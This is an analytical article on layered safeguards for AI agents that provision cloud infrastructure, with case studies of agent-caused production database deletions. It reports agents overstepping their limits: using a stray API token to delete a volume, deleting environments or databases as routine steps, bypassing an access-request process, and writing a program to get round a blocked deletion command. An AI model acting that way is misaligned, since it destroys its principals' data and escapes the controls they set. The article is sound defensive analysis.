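Running an agent also costs money, because each time it calls a language model, the provider charges for the tokens (pieces of text) that go in and come out. This charge has little to do with the infrastructure the agent chooses. Amazon's new Ergo model, for example, costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to Goldstuck in *AWS re:Invent*. An agent that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 while setting up the GPU environment would cost $1.30, which is what the eight machines cost in about 15 seconds.

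AWS announced Amazon Bedrock Gateway in December 2026 to limit model spending. Administrators choose which models each team may use and set dollar budgets for users, groups or applications. Matt Garman of AWS said that the gateway enforces the budget before a request reaches the model, rather than relying on an alert about an old bill. Goldstuck reports that customers will see their model spending within minutes and can have the gateway stop further spending at the limit. A single request may still slightly exceed the limit, because nobody knows the length of the model's answer in advance.

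Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026) reports that the new spending limit is still in closed testing, so customers can't rely on it yet. Before the gateway, AWS customers could build something similar themselves. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* describes a setup that combines labels that attribute costs to teams and users, budgets with alerts at several levels, and a small program that stops usage at the cap.

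A team needs separate limits on model spending and infrastructure spending. A gateway budget would not stop the GPU machines, because starting them isn't a model request. If the machines run the company's own language model, the cost of that model is also billed as infrastructure. A machine quota wouldn't stop an agent from spending all night asking a model how to fix the same error.

*AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (ITPro, 2026) reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped its users' AI spending. The article doesn't attribute the overrun to a runaway agent, so it is better evidence that ordinary AI use can exceed a forecast than that agents start too many machines.

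### False bills

A spending control can also act on an incorrect cost estimate. In July 2026, AWS showed customers around the world estimated bills of billions or trillions of dollars. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* (2026) traces this to a unit-price error in the system that calculates estimates. AWS confirmed that the figures didn't reflect real usage. One customer, whose monthly bill had never exceeded two cents, received an alert for $1.5 billion, according to TechSpot's *AWS billing goes haywire* (2026).

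An automatic action triggered by such an estimate could have shut down a healthy system. AWS also paused its estimates while it fixed the fault, so a real overrun might have gone unnoticed for longer than usual, which would have increased *L* in the formula.

Automatic actions should be easy to reverse, because the reported cost may be wrong. Blocking new machines because of a false bill is a nuisance, and stopping a batch job may waste some work, but deleting a database does permanent damage. A program can also compare the reported cost with the number of machines running. Eight machines at $40 an hour can't cost $1.5 billion in a month, so a person should review a bill of that size before anything shuts down.

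## Which control belongs at which layer

The six kinds of control differ in what information they receive, who can change them, whether they keep a running count and how soon they act. Each difference leads to a rule about which layer a control belongs in.

### Four placement rules

A control belongs at the earliest layer that receives the fact it checks, because a change refused early doesn't have to be undone. A setting that makes a storage bucket public is in the Terraform files, so a scanner can find it while the agent is still writing them. The deletion of a database first appears in the plan, and an unlisted host may not appear anywhere until a job tries to connect to it. The fact also has to come from a reliable source, so it is better to check the account name in the credential than one the model wrote, even if the model's is available earlier.

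An early refusal helps the agent only if it includes a reason. In Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says that in his experience an agent refused without an explanation tries another way to reach the same goal, and that agents do much better when told why an action is forbidden. He gives no figures, but returning a reason takes almost no extra work.

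Any ban on irreversible harm should be repeated at a layer the agent cannot change. Brandwine describes agents that were told to upgrade a database and treated deleting it as a valid step, with no attacker involved. A plan rule can catch such a deletion, but the agent might be able to edit the rule or delete the database without going through the plan. A service control policy (SCP) still applies in both cases.

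Backups let an organisation recover from some harms that would otherwise be permanent. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. If the agent deletes the database, the organisation then loses only the records added since the last backup. Backups can't undo a data leak, so bans on sending data out need a second layer more than most other rules do.

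Quantity limits belong at a layer that keeps a count. An agent can exceed a per-call limit by repeating the call, but a quota of two machines still applies no matter how many calls the agent makes. Philogene describes a permitted call repeated in a retry loop as both a success for the permission system and a budget incident.

Delayed controls, such as budget actions, drift detection and monitoring, limit loss after the event. They help most with harms that grow over time, such as surplus machines or a public bucket, and least with a deletion. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose measuring "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. This measure is useful for a public bucket but much less so for a deleted database.

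AWS chief executive Matt Garman makes a similar point in arguing against kill switches for AI. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* quotes him as saying that nobody relies on a car's emergency brake "as their main source of protection". The comparison also fits a budget action that shuts down machines.

### Five harms against six layers

The table covers each of the running example's five mistakes at each of the six layers. Each cell is for the case where the request reaches that layer and somebody has written a suitable rule.

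| Mistake | Policy engine | Plan checks | Cloud permissions | Admission control | Egress inspection | Budgets and quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the old database | Prevents | Prevents, and drift detection detects a direct deletion | Prevents | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see |
| Makes the bucket public | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see |
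| Creates eight GPU machines | Prevents in a single call | Prevents | Does not see the number | Limits pods, not machines | Does not see | Limits |
| Gives the container host privileges | Prevents if it receives the manifest | Does not see | Does not see | Prevents | Does not see | Does not see |
| Sends data to an unlisted host | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see | Prevents | Does not see |

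Several of these cells are open to argument.

Cloud permissions can block the deletion only by blocking similar ones too. Help Net Security's *Securing agentic AI with intent-based permissions* (2025) points out that a permission system can't distinguish a routine clean-up from an unauthorised deletion. It proposes permissions that also consider the purpose, based on facts such as the type of task and the sensitivity of the data. Sensitivity would help here if somebody had labelled the database, but the stated purpose wouldn't, because the agent believes it is removing a duplicate.

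The same layer prevents the public bucket only if the account-wide block on public access is on and an SCP protects that setting. For an account that relies on SCPs alone, the table entry would be "does not see".

In the example, admission control doesn't prevent the deletion because the database is an ordinary cloud resource. It would if the team managed its databases as cluster objects and the agent had no other way to reach them. Similarly, a scanner would find the privileged container if the agent sent its manifest through the code repository instead of straight to the cluster.

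An endpoint policy that refuses deletions checks the requested operation, as a permission rule does, so it does not fill the cell for egress inspection. Cloud permissions could reduce the damage from the unlisted host by limiting what the job can read, but they do not control the connection itself.

Only one layer stops the data from leaving, but for the other four mistakes, a team has some choice about where to put a second check.

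### The example with every layer in place

Suppose the team has set up all six layers as follows.

- The gateway lets the agent start Terraform runs that only plan, and submit manifests to the cluster. It refuses every other tool call.
- Plan rules reject public buckets and more than two GPU machines, and they hold database deletions for human approval.
- The account blocks public access to storage, and an SCP protects that setting and denies database deletion.
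- The cluster enforces the Baseline standard.
- A DNS filter and a network firewall allow the job to reach only approved destinations.
- A provider quota allows two GPU machines, and a budget action covers the remaining spending.

The agent writes its Terraform code and starts a run. The gateway allows the call because it only requests a plan. The plan fails with messages about the bucket and the machines, and the agent corrects both. The database deletion waits for a reviewer, who finds that the records exist nowhere else and rejects it. The agent restores the database's definition in the code, and the pipeline applies the new plan.

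Next, the agent submits the batch job. The API server accepts the Job object but rejects its pod because the container is privileged. The agent reads the event log and removes the setting, and the job starts. When the job looks up the unlisted host, the DNS filter blocks the query. The job fails, and the developer has to decide whether the job needs that destination.

The controls catch three mistakes before any infrastructure changes, one before the container starts and one before any data leaves. The SCP, the quota and the budget action have not been triggered, which could make them look unnecessary.

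### Removing one layer at a time

The next table shows which mistakes get through when the team removes a layer. In the right-hand column, the agent has a command shell and a cloud credential, so it calls the cloud API directly to create the bucket and machines and to delete the database. It still sends the container's manifest to the cluster.

| Layer removed | Gets through with the code pipeline | Gets through with direct API calls |
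|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Policy engine | Nothing | Nothing |
| Plan checks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cloud permission limits | Nothing | Public bucket and deleted database |
| Admission control | Privileged container | Privileged container |
| Egress inspection | Data sent to the unlisted host | Data sent to the unlisted host |
| Budgets and quotas | Nothing | Eight GPU machines |

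Without plan checks, the code pipeline still doesn't cause any of the harms, but it leaves a half-finished apply that somebody has to sort out. The apply creates two machines and fails on the other six because of the quota. The account setting keeps the bucket private, and the SCP blocks the deletion.

Without admission control, the container gets host privileges. If these include access to its node's network, a Kubernetes network policy may no longer restrict the container, so the data could leave unless the team has a separate firewall.

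In both columns, another layer would also stop everything the policy engine stops, partly because the example sends infrastructure changes through Terraform. If the agent instead created resources with tools behind the gateway, the policy engine would be the first layer to catch the bucket, the machines and the deletion. The gateway can also hold the cloud credential for those tools. A team that removes the gateway and gives the credential to the agent moves from the middle column to the right-hand one.

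Direct calls cause no harm while every layer works, but they leave no backup if one fails. In the code pipeline, two layers can stop each of the bucket, machine and database mistakes. With direct calls, only one layer stops each of the five mistakes, so any single misconfiguration in the account, cluster, network or quota lets at least one through. These counts assume that layers fail independently, which isn't always true.

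The obvious improvement is to take the credential away from the agent. AWS also recommends sending agents through its MCP servers where possible, though its rules for that path still don't cover shell commands. The privileged container and the unlisted host each have only one layer of control, even in the code pipeline. A team can scan manifests in the repository to add a check for the container. To protect the data, it can use both a DNS filter and a firewall, and give the job access only to the files it needs.

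### HashiCorp, Qovery and AWS compared

Vendors have published their own schemes for combining controls, and each divides the problem differently.

HashiCorp describes five layers and breaks them down into 11 controls. Provenance supplies the agent with approved modules and company standards, policy checks each run, and identity gives the agent narrow, temporary credentials. Isolation limits how far a mistake can spread, for example by mapping each agent to one Terraform workspace. Audit keeps the plan, the policy results and the approvals.

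The scheme controls the code pipeline well, but it depends on every agent's change going through HCP Terraform, which HashiCorp sells. HashiCorp rightly tells readers not to give AI "a path around the controls", but the five layers don't block such a path if one exists. The scheme includes network isolation but doesn't cover the traffic of a program the agent has deployed. In a separate article, HashiCorp lists seven layers, including self-service and lifecycle management, so the number of layers depends on what it is explaining.

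Romaric Philogene of Qovery divides the market into four product categories: policy engines, governance platforms for infrastructure code, runtime security for AI, and constrained provisioning platforms. Qovery sells the last of these. Philogene recommends one product from each category, on top of the cloud provider's own controls.

His comparison candidly rates Qovery's budget controls as partial and says that Qovery needs the other categories. But it puts SCPs, quotas and Kubernetes admission control "underneath" the four categories, although these are the controls that still work when an agent calls an API directly. A team could buy all four products and still leave the agent able to delete the database. The ratings also come from vendors' documentation, so they show which features exist but not how well they work.

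AWS divides its Trust in Depth scheme into "scope", "know", "bound" and "observe". HeadTopics' *AWS, AI 에이전트 통제 기술 '트러스트 인 디스' 공개* explains these most clearly, but it is a Korean aggregator's summary of a news report, so the details need some caution. It describes "scope" as limiting access, "know" as identifying who acted, "bound" as controlling the range of actions, and "observe" as monitoring and audit. ITPro places IAM for Agents under "scope", though a product that gives each agent an identity would seem to fit "know" equally well.

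These questions are useful for any agent, but none of the four words concerns quantity. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reports that the spending limits AWS announced at the same event apply to the use of AI models. AWS does offer quotas and budget actions, so the gap is only in the scheme. Help Net Security adds that Greenlight doesn't support multi-agent systems yet.

AWS also has a commercial reason to present trust as the main obstacle. The Standard's *Amazon bets on trust to get businesses using AI agents* quotes analyst Jack Gold as saying that many AWS customers are delaying large deployments because of security and cost. These customers would presumably buy more from AWS if they felt safer.

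| Scheme | How it divides the problem | What its maker sells | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| HashiCorp's five layers | What each control contributes to a Terraform run | HCP Terraform | Changes that don't go through Terraform |
| Qovery's four categories | Types of product to buy | A constrained provisioning platform | Detailed treatment of the cloud's own limits |
| AWS's Trust in Depth | Questions about an agent's access and behaviour | Cloud services and agent controls | Limits on the quantity of resources |

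In all the schemes, controls should sit outside the model and every agent should have its own identity. The schemes differ on which part is central, and each vendor's choice is close to its own product. The number of layers is a poor basis for comparison, because five layers that all depend on one pipeline may protect less than two independent layers.

### Approved templates or broad tools

The sharpest disagreement is over what the agent should be able to request. A narrow interface limits it to choosing from approved templates and filling in a few settings. Broad tools let it attempt almost any operation, and whether the operation succeeds depends on several checks.

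Philogene argues for the narrow interface, because an agent can't request a public bucket if no template offers one. A narrow interface is also easier to test. Five templates with three settings each and four choices per setting give 5 × 4³ = 320 possible requests. A program can test all of them, but not every parameter combination for the 15,000 operations behind AWS's managed server.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives a practitioner's example of a test agent built to file access requests for employees. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. The article recommends giving the agent authority to submit one specific request, once, with an expiry date. For riskier requests, the person should confirm with something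 the agent can't produce, such as a passkey.

The story supports giving agents narrow authority, but a narrow form isn't enough on its own. The agent in the story already had one and could still reach the permission system. A template service fails in the same way if the agent keeps a cloud credential.

Templates also leave some of the five mistakes possible. An agent can create four environments with two GPU machines each unless another control counts them. A template can lock a container's security settings, but it can't control what the program inside sends over the network. If the service deletes temporary environments automatically, as Qovery's does when a code change closes, it could also delete valuable data inside them.

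The main drawback of templates is that they are inflexible. An agent that investigates an unfamiliar outage or moves an old system to a new region may need operations that no template includes. It may then have to wait for the people who maintain the templates to add them, which is the kind of delay the agent was supposed to remove.

Garman argues for greater freedom. According to Albertson, he says companies that can't trust agents will use them only for small tasks. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* says that agents are valuable because they adapt to new situations, and proposes surrounding them with a "security box". Fixed controls outside the agent determine which tools, operations and data it can reach, and the agent chooses its own method within those limits. The organisation decides how wide the box should be, so this approach can also include templates.

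Broad tools shift work to the people who write the limits, who must anticipate harmful combinations across many services and update the rules when the provider adds operations. An agent with many tools also has more ways to attempt a task after a refusal. In explaining its policy engine, AWS cites this ability to find several ways to solve a problem as a reason to treat the model as untrusted.

Human approval isn't enough on its own, because busy reviewers may stop reading what they approve. AWS also warns of this, and Brandwine compares such reviewers to hospital staff who stop reacting after many false alarms. Computertrends reports the same concern from Shawn Bice of AWS, who wants people to supervise agents that have verified limits instead of approving each action. The problem is plausible even though all three sources are connected to a company that sells automated controls.

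AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* argues that full access is risky and read-only access wastes most of an agent's value, so agents should gain permissions through sustained reliability and lose them when their performance falls. This works well for frequent mistakes that a team can reverse, but less well for rare disasters. If an agent completes *n* similar, independent tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean runs, a failure rate of 1% is still possible, and one failure may be enough to lose a database. AWS's principles allow for this by keeping some limits in place however well the agent performs.

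Templates are probably the better default for provisioning, because much of the work is repetitive and a company can describe most of what it needs in advance. Broad tools make more sense for investigation, and for experiments in an account that contains nothing valuable. An agent can work freely in that account and submit the result through the narrow template interface when it is ready for production.

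### A minimum set for a small team

A small team should start with controls that prevent permanent harm and need little maintenance. The steps below use AWS's names, but the same order works on other clouds.

1. Give the agent its own role in an account that holds nothing irreplaceable. In the running example, this means moving the old database or its records elsewhere first.
2. Keep backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them, and restore one to confirm that it works.
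3. Turn on the account-wide block on public storage, and use an SCP to protect it and to deny database deletion. SCPs don't apply to an organisation's management account, so a team with a single account needs a second one for the agent.
4. Request a low GPU quota, give temporary machines an expiry time and set a budget alert.
5. If the team uses Kubernetes, apply the Baseline standard to the agent's namespace. Block outbound connections by default and allow only the destinations that the jobs need.
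6. Let the agent propose Terraform plans but not apply them, with a person approving any deletion.

The first three steps deal with the database and the bucket, the fourth with the machines, and the fifth with the container and the unlisted host. The last step gives the team a second check on the first three mistakes. A team that already uses Terraform can take that step much earlier, because it has already done most of the work.

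This order leaves out a policy engine for tool calls. Rittenhouse and Johnson would disagree, since they consider refusing tool calls by default the most critical pattern for agent security. Their advice fits an agent with a fixed set of tools and no shell. Small teams more often use a coding assistant with a shell, and a gateway doesn't check the commands the assistant runs there. AWS's adoption order also starts with permissions: first an audit with read-only access as the default, then separate roles and boundaries, and then different rules for agents and people.

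### A fuller set for many accounts

An organisation with dozens of accounts may also not know which agents it has, so its first step would be to list them.

1. Record every agent, its role and the person responsible for it. Observer notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends naming responsible people and keeping records of what agents do. ETV Bharat reports that AWS Continuum, a security platform, has a new feature that finds agents running inside an organisation.
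2. Group the accounts by purpose and apply the small team's account settings, SCPs and quotas to each group. Add permission boundaries to agents' roles, and use resource control policies to keep outsiders away from stored data.
3. Remove cloud credentials and shells from agents that don't need them. Put their tools behind a gateway that refuses calls by default, and set a date for moving its rules from logging to enforcement.
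4. Offer approved modules or templates for common requests. Keep the plan rules in a repository that agents can't write to, and reserve human approval for production data, wider permissions and public access.
5. Install the same basic admission rules in every cluster, and send outbound traffic through firewalls that the central team controls. Add endpoint policies for storage.
6. Add monitoring and practise the response to an alert. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend starting with the riskiest agents and collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before adjusting detection rules. Their response plan includes revoking credentials, suspending sessions and blocking outbound traffic.
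7. Allow more automatic approval for one type of operation at a time, based on records of what the agent recommended, what the reviewer decided and what happened.

Monitoring comes late in this order because an untuned detector would watch the riskiest agents for a month before its alerts became useful, and the preventive controls have to work during that month. Logging should still start at the first step because the later steps depend on the records.

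An organisation that uses several clouds has to repeat the second and third steps for each one. It can keep one list of agents and one set of requirements, but different people may have to write and test the rules for each cloud.

AWS recommends testing agents again after a model update, and says that new tools and changed prompts can introduce failures too. An agent that has earned automatic approval for creating test environments should go back to human review when its model changes, at least until it passes the same tests again.

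## What recorded accidents show about missing layers

Public accounts of three accidents between December 2025 and April 2026 are detailed enough to work out which layers were missing. In two of them, an agent deleted a company's production database and the founder published an account. The third was an outage inside AWS, and Amazon disputes the *Financial Times*' account of its cause. None of the accounts mentions an attacker.

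### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, ran the course platform on AWS and managed it with Terraform. Writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he gives this sequence for the evening of 26 February:

1. He began deploying a second website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent advised a separate set-up, but he added the site to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
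2. He was working on a new computer, and the project's state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore planned to create all the existing infrastructure again.
3. He stopped the apply partway through and told the agent to delete only the duplicates it had just made.
4. While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it, and the production state file replaced the current one without his noticing.
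5. The agent said that `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, would be simpler than removing the remaining duplicates individually. He let it run.

The command deleted the database, the private network, the container cluster and the load balancers. Before the state file changed, the same command would have removed only duplicates, so Grigorev could not judge the danger from its name. A list of the resources it was about to delete would have shown the danger.

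In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he adds that the first plan contained about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He had turned off the agent's permission prompts, so it was already applying the plan by the time he realized this.

He expected to restore the database from the previous night's backup, but the automated snapshots had disappeared too. AWS support told him the API request was to delete everything. Support also found a snapshot he couldn't see in his account, and AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. To get a fast response, he had to upgrade his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

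That recovery depended on a copy he hadn't known about and couldn't reach himself. He has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and created backups outside Terraform's control. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. It kept its production database on a volume, a persistent disk, at the hosting company Railway. On Friday 24 April, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, PocketOS's test environment. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It found an API token in an unrelated file and sent Railway one request, and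 the deletion took nine seconds.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he didn't know it could also delete production data, and that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all. Railway disputes the second point. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says this token covered the whole account and that narrower ones existed for a single workspace, project or environment. Railway also has a login system through which users grant permissions to outside applications.

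Crane was therefore wrong that every token has full power, but his complaint was partly justified. The narrower tokens differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe any that allow only domain changes. Even a token for the production project might have been able to delete the production volume. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make it obvious which token to choose.

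In what Crane calls a confession, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model generates it in answer to a question. The rule the agent quoted forbade destructive *git* commands, and deleting a volume isn't one, so a model that followed the rule to the letter could still have sent the request. Crane's conclusion that system prompts advise but don't enforce holds whether or not the agent's explanation is accurate.

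### Why the first reports described a permanent loss

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. His newest usable backup was three months old. He restored it and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The backups were missing because wiping a Railway volume also deletes all its backups. Railway warns of this in its manual, and Crane quotes the warning in his post. In its instructions for database backups, Railway says these backups protect against mistakes in the data, and recommends separate database exports in case someone deletes the volume itself.

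Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway both confirmed the recovery, which took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had spoken to Crane. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

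The two accounts are consistent, because Crane reported what he could see on Saturday and Railway later used copies that he couldn't see. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and the caution is fair because the confirmation comes from the two companies involved. Most of the outage was time spent reaching someone who could start the restore.

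Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but its API erased them at once. The company knew about this difference. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help after an API request deleted a volume on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS accident. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same delay for API volume deletions. Railway now also delays deleting the backups.

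### The AWS outage and Kiro

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses internally. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour AWS interruption the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

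Amazon rejected this account the next day. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts.

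These explanations are largely compatible. An overly broad role explains how a user or agent could delete the environment, but not why Kiro would choose to. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. If the newspaper's sources are right, both Kiro's choice of a destructive method and the misconfigured role that allowed it contributed to the deletion.

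Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the published accounts don't include the figures needed to check this.

Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. This seems consistent with Amazon's explanation of user error, because a second reviewer is a normal response to human mistakes too. The Decoder, however, suggests that the two are hard to reconcile.

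The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that this event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The public record therefore supports one AWS outage with a disputed cause, and contains much less information about the other event.

### Which layers could have stopped them

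The table's entries are inferences from the published accounts. Nobody has repeated the accidents with the missing controls in place, and too little is public about Kiro's route to production to be confident about the Kiro column.

| Layer | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine for tool calls | Only if the agent had no shell | Only if the agent had no shell | Possibly, depending on the route |
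| Plan checks | Yes, if every destroy had to pass them | No, because there was no plan | Only if the change went through infrastructure code |
| Permission limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admission control | No | No | No sign that it applied |
| Egress inspection | Not without also blocking useful AWS calls | Yes, if the agent didn't need Railway's API | Probably not |
| Budgets and quotas | No | No | No |

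Each agent had some controls around it. Grigorev's agent had permission prompts, but he had turned them off, and his nightly backups disappeared with the database. PocketOS had written rules for its agent, and Railway had narrower tokens and a delay in the dashboard, but the agent's request used neither. At AWS, Kiro had its own authorisation step and a second approval was normally required, though the newspaper's sources say that requirement didn't apply in this case.

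Permission limits are the only layer that could have stopped all three deletions, but each case needed a different limit. Grigorev wanted his agent to delete some resources that evening, so a ban on all deletion would have blocked the clean-up too. A separate account for the new website would have allowed the clean-up while keeping the course platform out of the agent's reach. For PocketOS, the simplest limit would have been to keep the token off the machine where the agent worked. AWS needed to give the agent a narrower role than the engineer's own.

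Plan checks could have caught the DataTalks.Club accident at two points. A limit of, say, 20 new resources would have rejected the first plan, which contained about a hundred. An ordinary rule against deleting databases would have blocked the final destroy. Both checks would have needed a pipeline that the agent couldn't skip. Grigorev considers such a pipeline excessive for one person, since he would be approving his own runs.

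Egress inspection is harder in the PocketOS case than the table's short answer implies. Railway's API accepts different operations at the same web address and identifies each one from the request body. If the agent had a legitimate reason to use that API, a firewall rule allowing the domain would also have let the deletion through. A decrypting proxy could have blocked the deletion if someone had written a rule for that operation.

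Human approval matters in all these cases, though it isn't one of the six layers. Grigorev watched the agent propose the destroy command and thought it sensible, so he would probably have confirmed it if prompted. A second person who read the list of resources might have objected. A reviewer might also have objected in the Kiro case, if they could see that "recreate" began with deletion.

Approval also covers accidents that limits on the agent miss. After outages at its online store in March 2026, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki (Fortune, 2026). The engineer made the change, so narrowing the agent's permissions wouldn't have prevented it. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

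### Deletion protection

Deletion protection is a setting that makes the provider refuse to delete a resource, such as a database, until somebody turns the setting off. A single mistaken request then fails, because deleting the resource takes two deliberate steps.

Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both AWS and Terraform. Terraform's setting is part of the code and stops Terraform from destroying the resource, but it has no effect on a direct API call. AWS's setting belongs to the database, so it blocks deletion by either route. If the AWS setting had been on during the destroy of 26 February, Terraform would probably have removed much of the platform but failed to delete the database, causing an outage without losing any records.

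Grigorev points out that anyone with enough permission can remove both protections from the command line, and an agent may look for another way after a refusal. In the Rootly interview, he recalls a post about a coding agent that was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a small program to do the same thing. The anecdote is second-hand, but guarding against this behavior takes little effort. The agent's role should not be able to change the protection setting, and any of its Terraform changes that affect that setting should require review.

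### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the provider accepts the request but keeps the data for a fixed period. Abdelwahab gives a simplified description of Railway's system, in which a program marks the volume as scheduled for deletion and calculates when to erase it. The customer can cancel the deletion until then. Unlike deletion protection, delayed deletion doesn't have to be set on each resource and still lets an agent finish a legitimate clean-up.

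The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 pm on Friday, Railway's 48-hour delay ends at 5 pm on Sunday, and a colleague who finds the problem at 9 am on Monday is 16 hours too late. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would have given him plenty of time. A team that doesn't work at weekends needs an alert that reaches someone, or a longer delay.

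Two requests for help on Railway's forum show what the delay leaves out:

- After muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported replacing a database volume by mistake, a reply explained that the grace period covers volumes a customer deletes, but not volumes a customer wiped.
- docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, had deleted data with a command inside the database. The volume still existed, so there was no deletion to cancel. A reply said Railway could do nothing without backups that the customer had made or enabled. The customer answered by citing Railway's own statement about disaster backups.

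It would therefore be unwise to plan on the kind of rescue PocketOS received.

Sometimes the person or program requesting a deletion can also waive the delay. ScyllaDB, a database company, used to delete a cluster's nightly backups together with the cluster. It now keeps them for one day by default, and customers can extend that to as many as 60 days. But the retention period is a parameter of the deletion request, and setting it to zero turns retention off. An agent that writes the request can choose zero, so a team would need to set the value somewhere the agent can't change it.

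### Backups under separate credentials

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. The automated snapshots at DataTalks.Club and the volume backups at PocketOS were useful against a bad update or a corrupted table, but in each case one request removed the customer's access to both the data and the backups.

Grigorev now exports the database each night to storage that Terraform doesn't manage, so another `terraform destroy` wouldn't delete the exports. He also keeps old versions of each file, so overwriting one doesn't remove the earlier copy. But the exports are in the same AWS account as the database, and an agent with administrator rights there could delete both. Keeping backups in a second account, with a credential that can add them but not remove them, would prevent this. He decided against separate accounts because of the extra work for one person.

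The older a backup is, the more data an organisation loses by restoring from it. DataTalks.Club's last nightly backup started at 2 am and the deletion happened at about 11 pm, so restoring from that backup alone could have lost up to 21 hours of homework. At PocketOS, restoring from the only copy Crane could access would have lost three months of data.

Restores also need testing. An hour after each nightly backup, Grigorev's new system creates a database from it, runs a simple query, and stops the copy, which it keeps until the next night. The check takes about half an hour. This confirms that the backup can be restored and that one table is readable, but not that the data is complete. Comparing row counts with the previous night's would catch more problems, such as an agent deleting half the records before the backup ran.

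None of these measures prevents an outage. The AWS interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the *Financial Times*, and no account of it mentions lost data. A service that can't tolerate an outage that long still needs the preventive layers.

### What 188 incidents can and cannot show

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Even if some are doubtful, there are enough cases to make the accidents above hard to dismiss as flukes. Teams can also use the collection to think of failures to test for.

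It can't show how often agents cause damage. That would require

accident rate = number of accidents ÷ number of agent runs

and nobody publishes the second number. If the 188 cases came from a million runs, the rate would be about one in 5,300. If they came from a billion, it would be one in 5.3 million. The first rate would worry any company whose agents work all day, and the second might be better than its engineers manage. A rising count has the same problem, since it may only mean that more people are using agents.

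The number of accidents is uncertain too, because collections depend on what people make public. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib. The customer who lost a volume to the same API 11 days earlier wrote in a support forum, and it is unclear from the thread whether an agent was responsible. Large companies have reasons to keep such accidents private, and the AWS outage became public through anonymous sources.

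Two reports of an accident don't always come from two witnesses. The AI Incident Database's entry for DataTalks.Club, *Incident 1424*, lists two reports, Grigorev's own post and a news article about his accident. The entry also names Terraform and AWS's database service among the "implicated AI systems", although neither is an AI system. Using that field to compare the safety of AI products would give misleading results.

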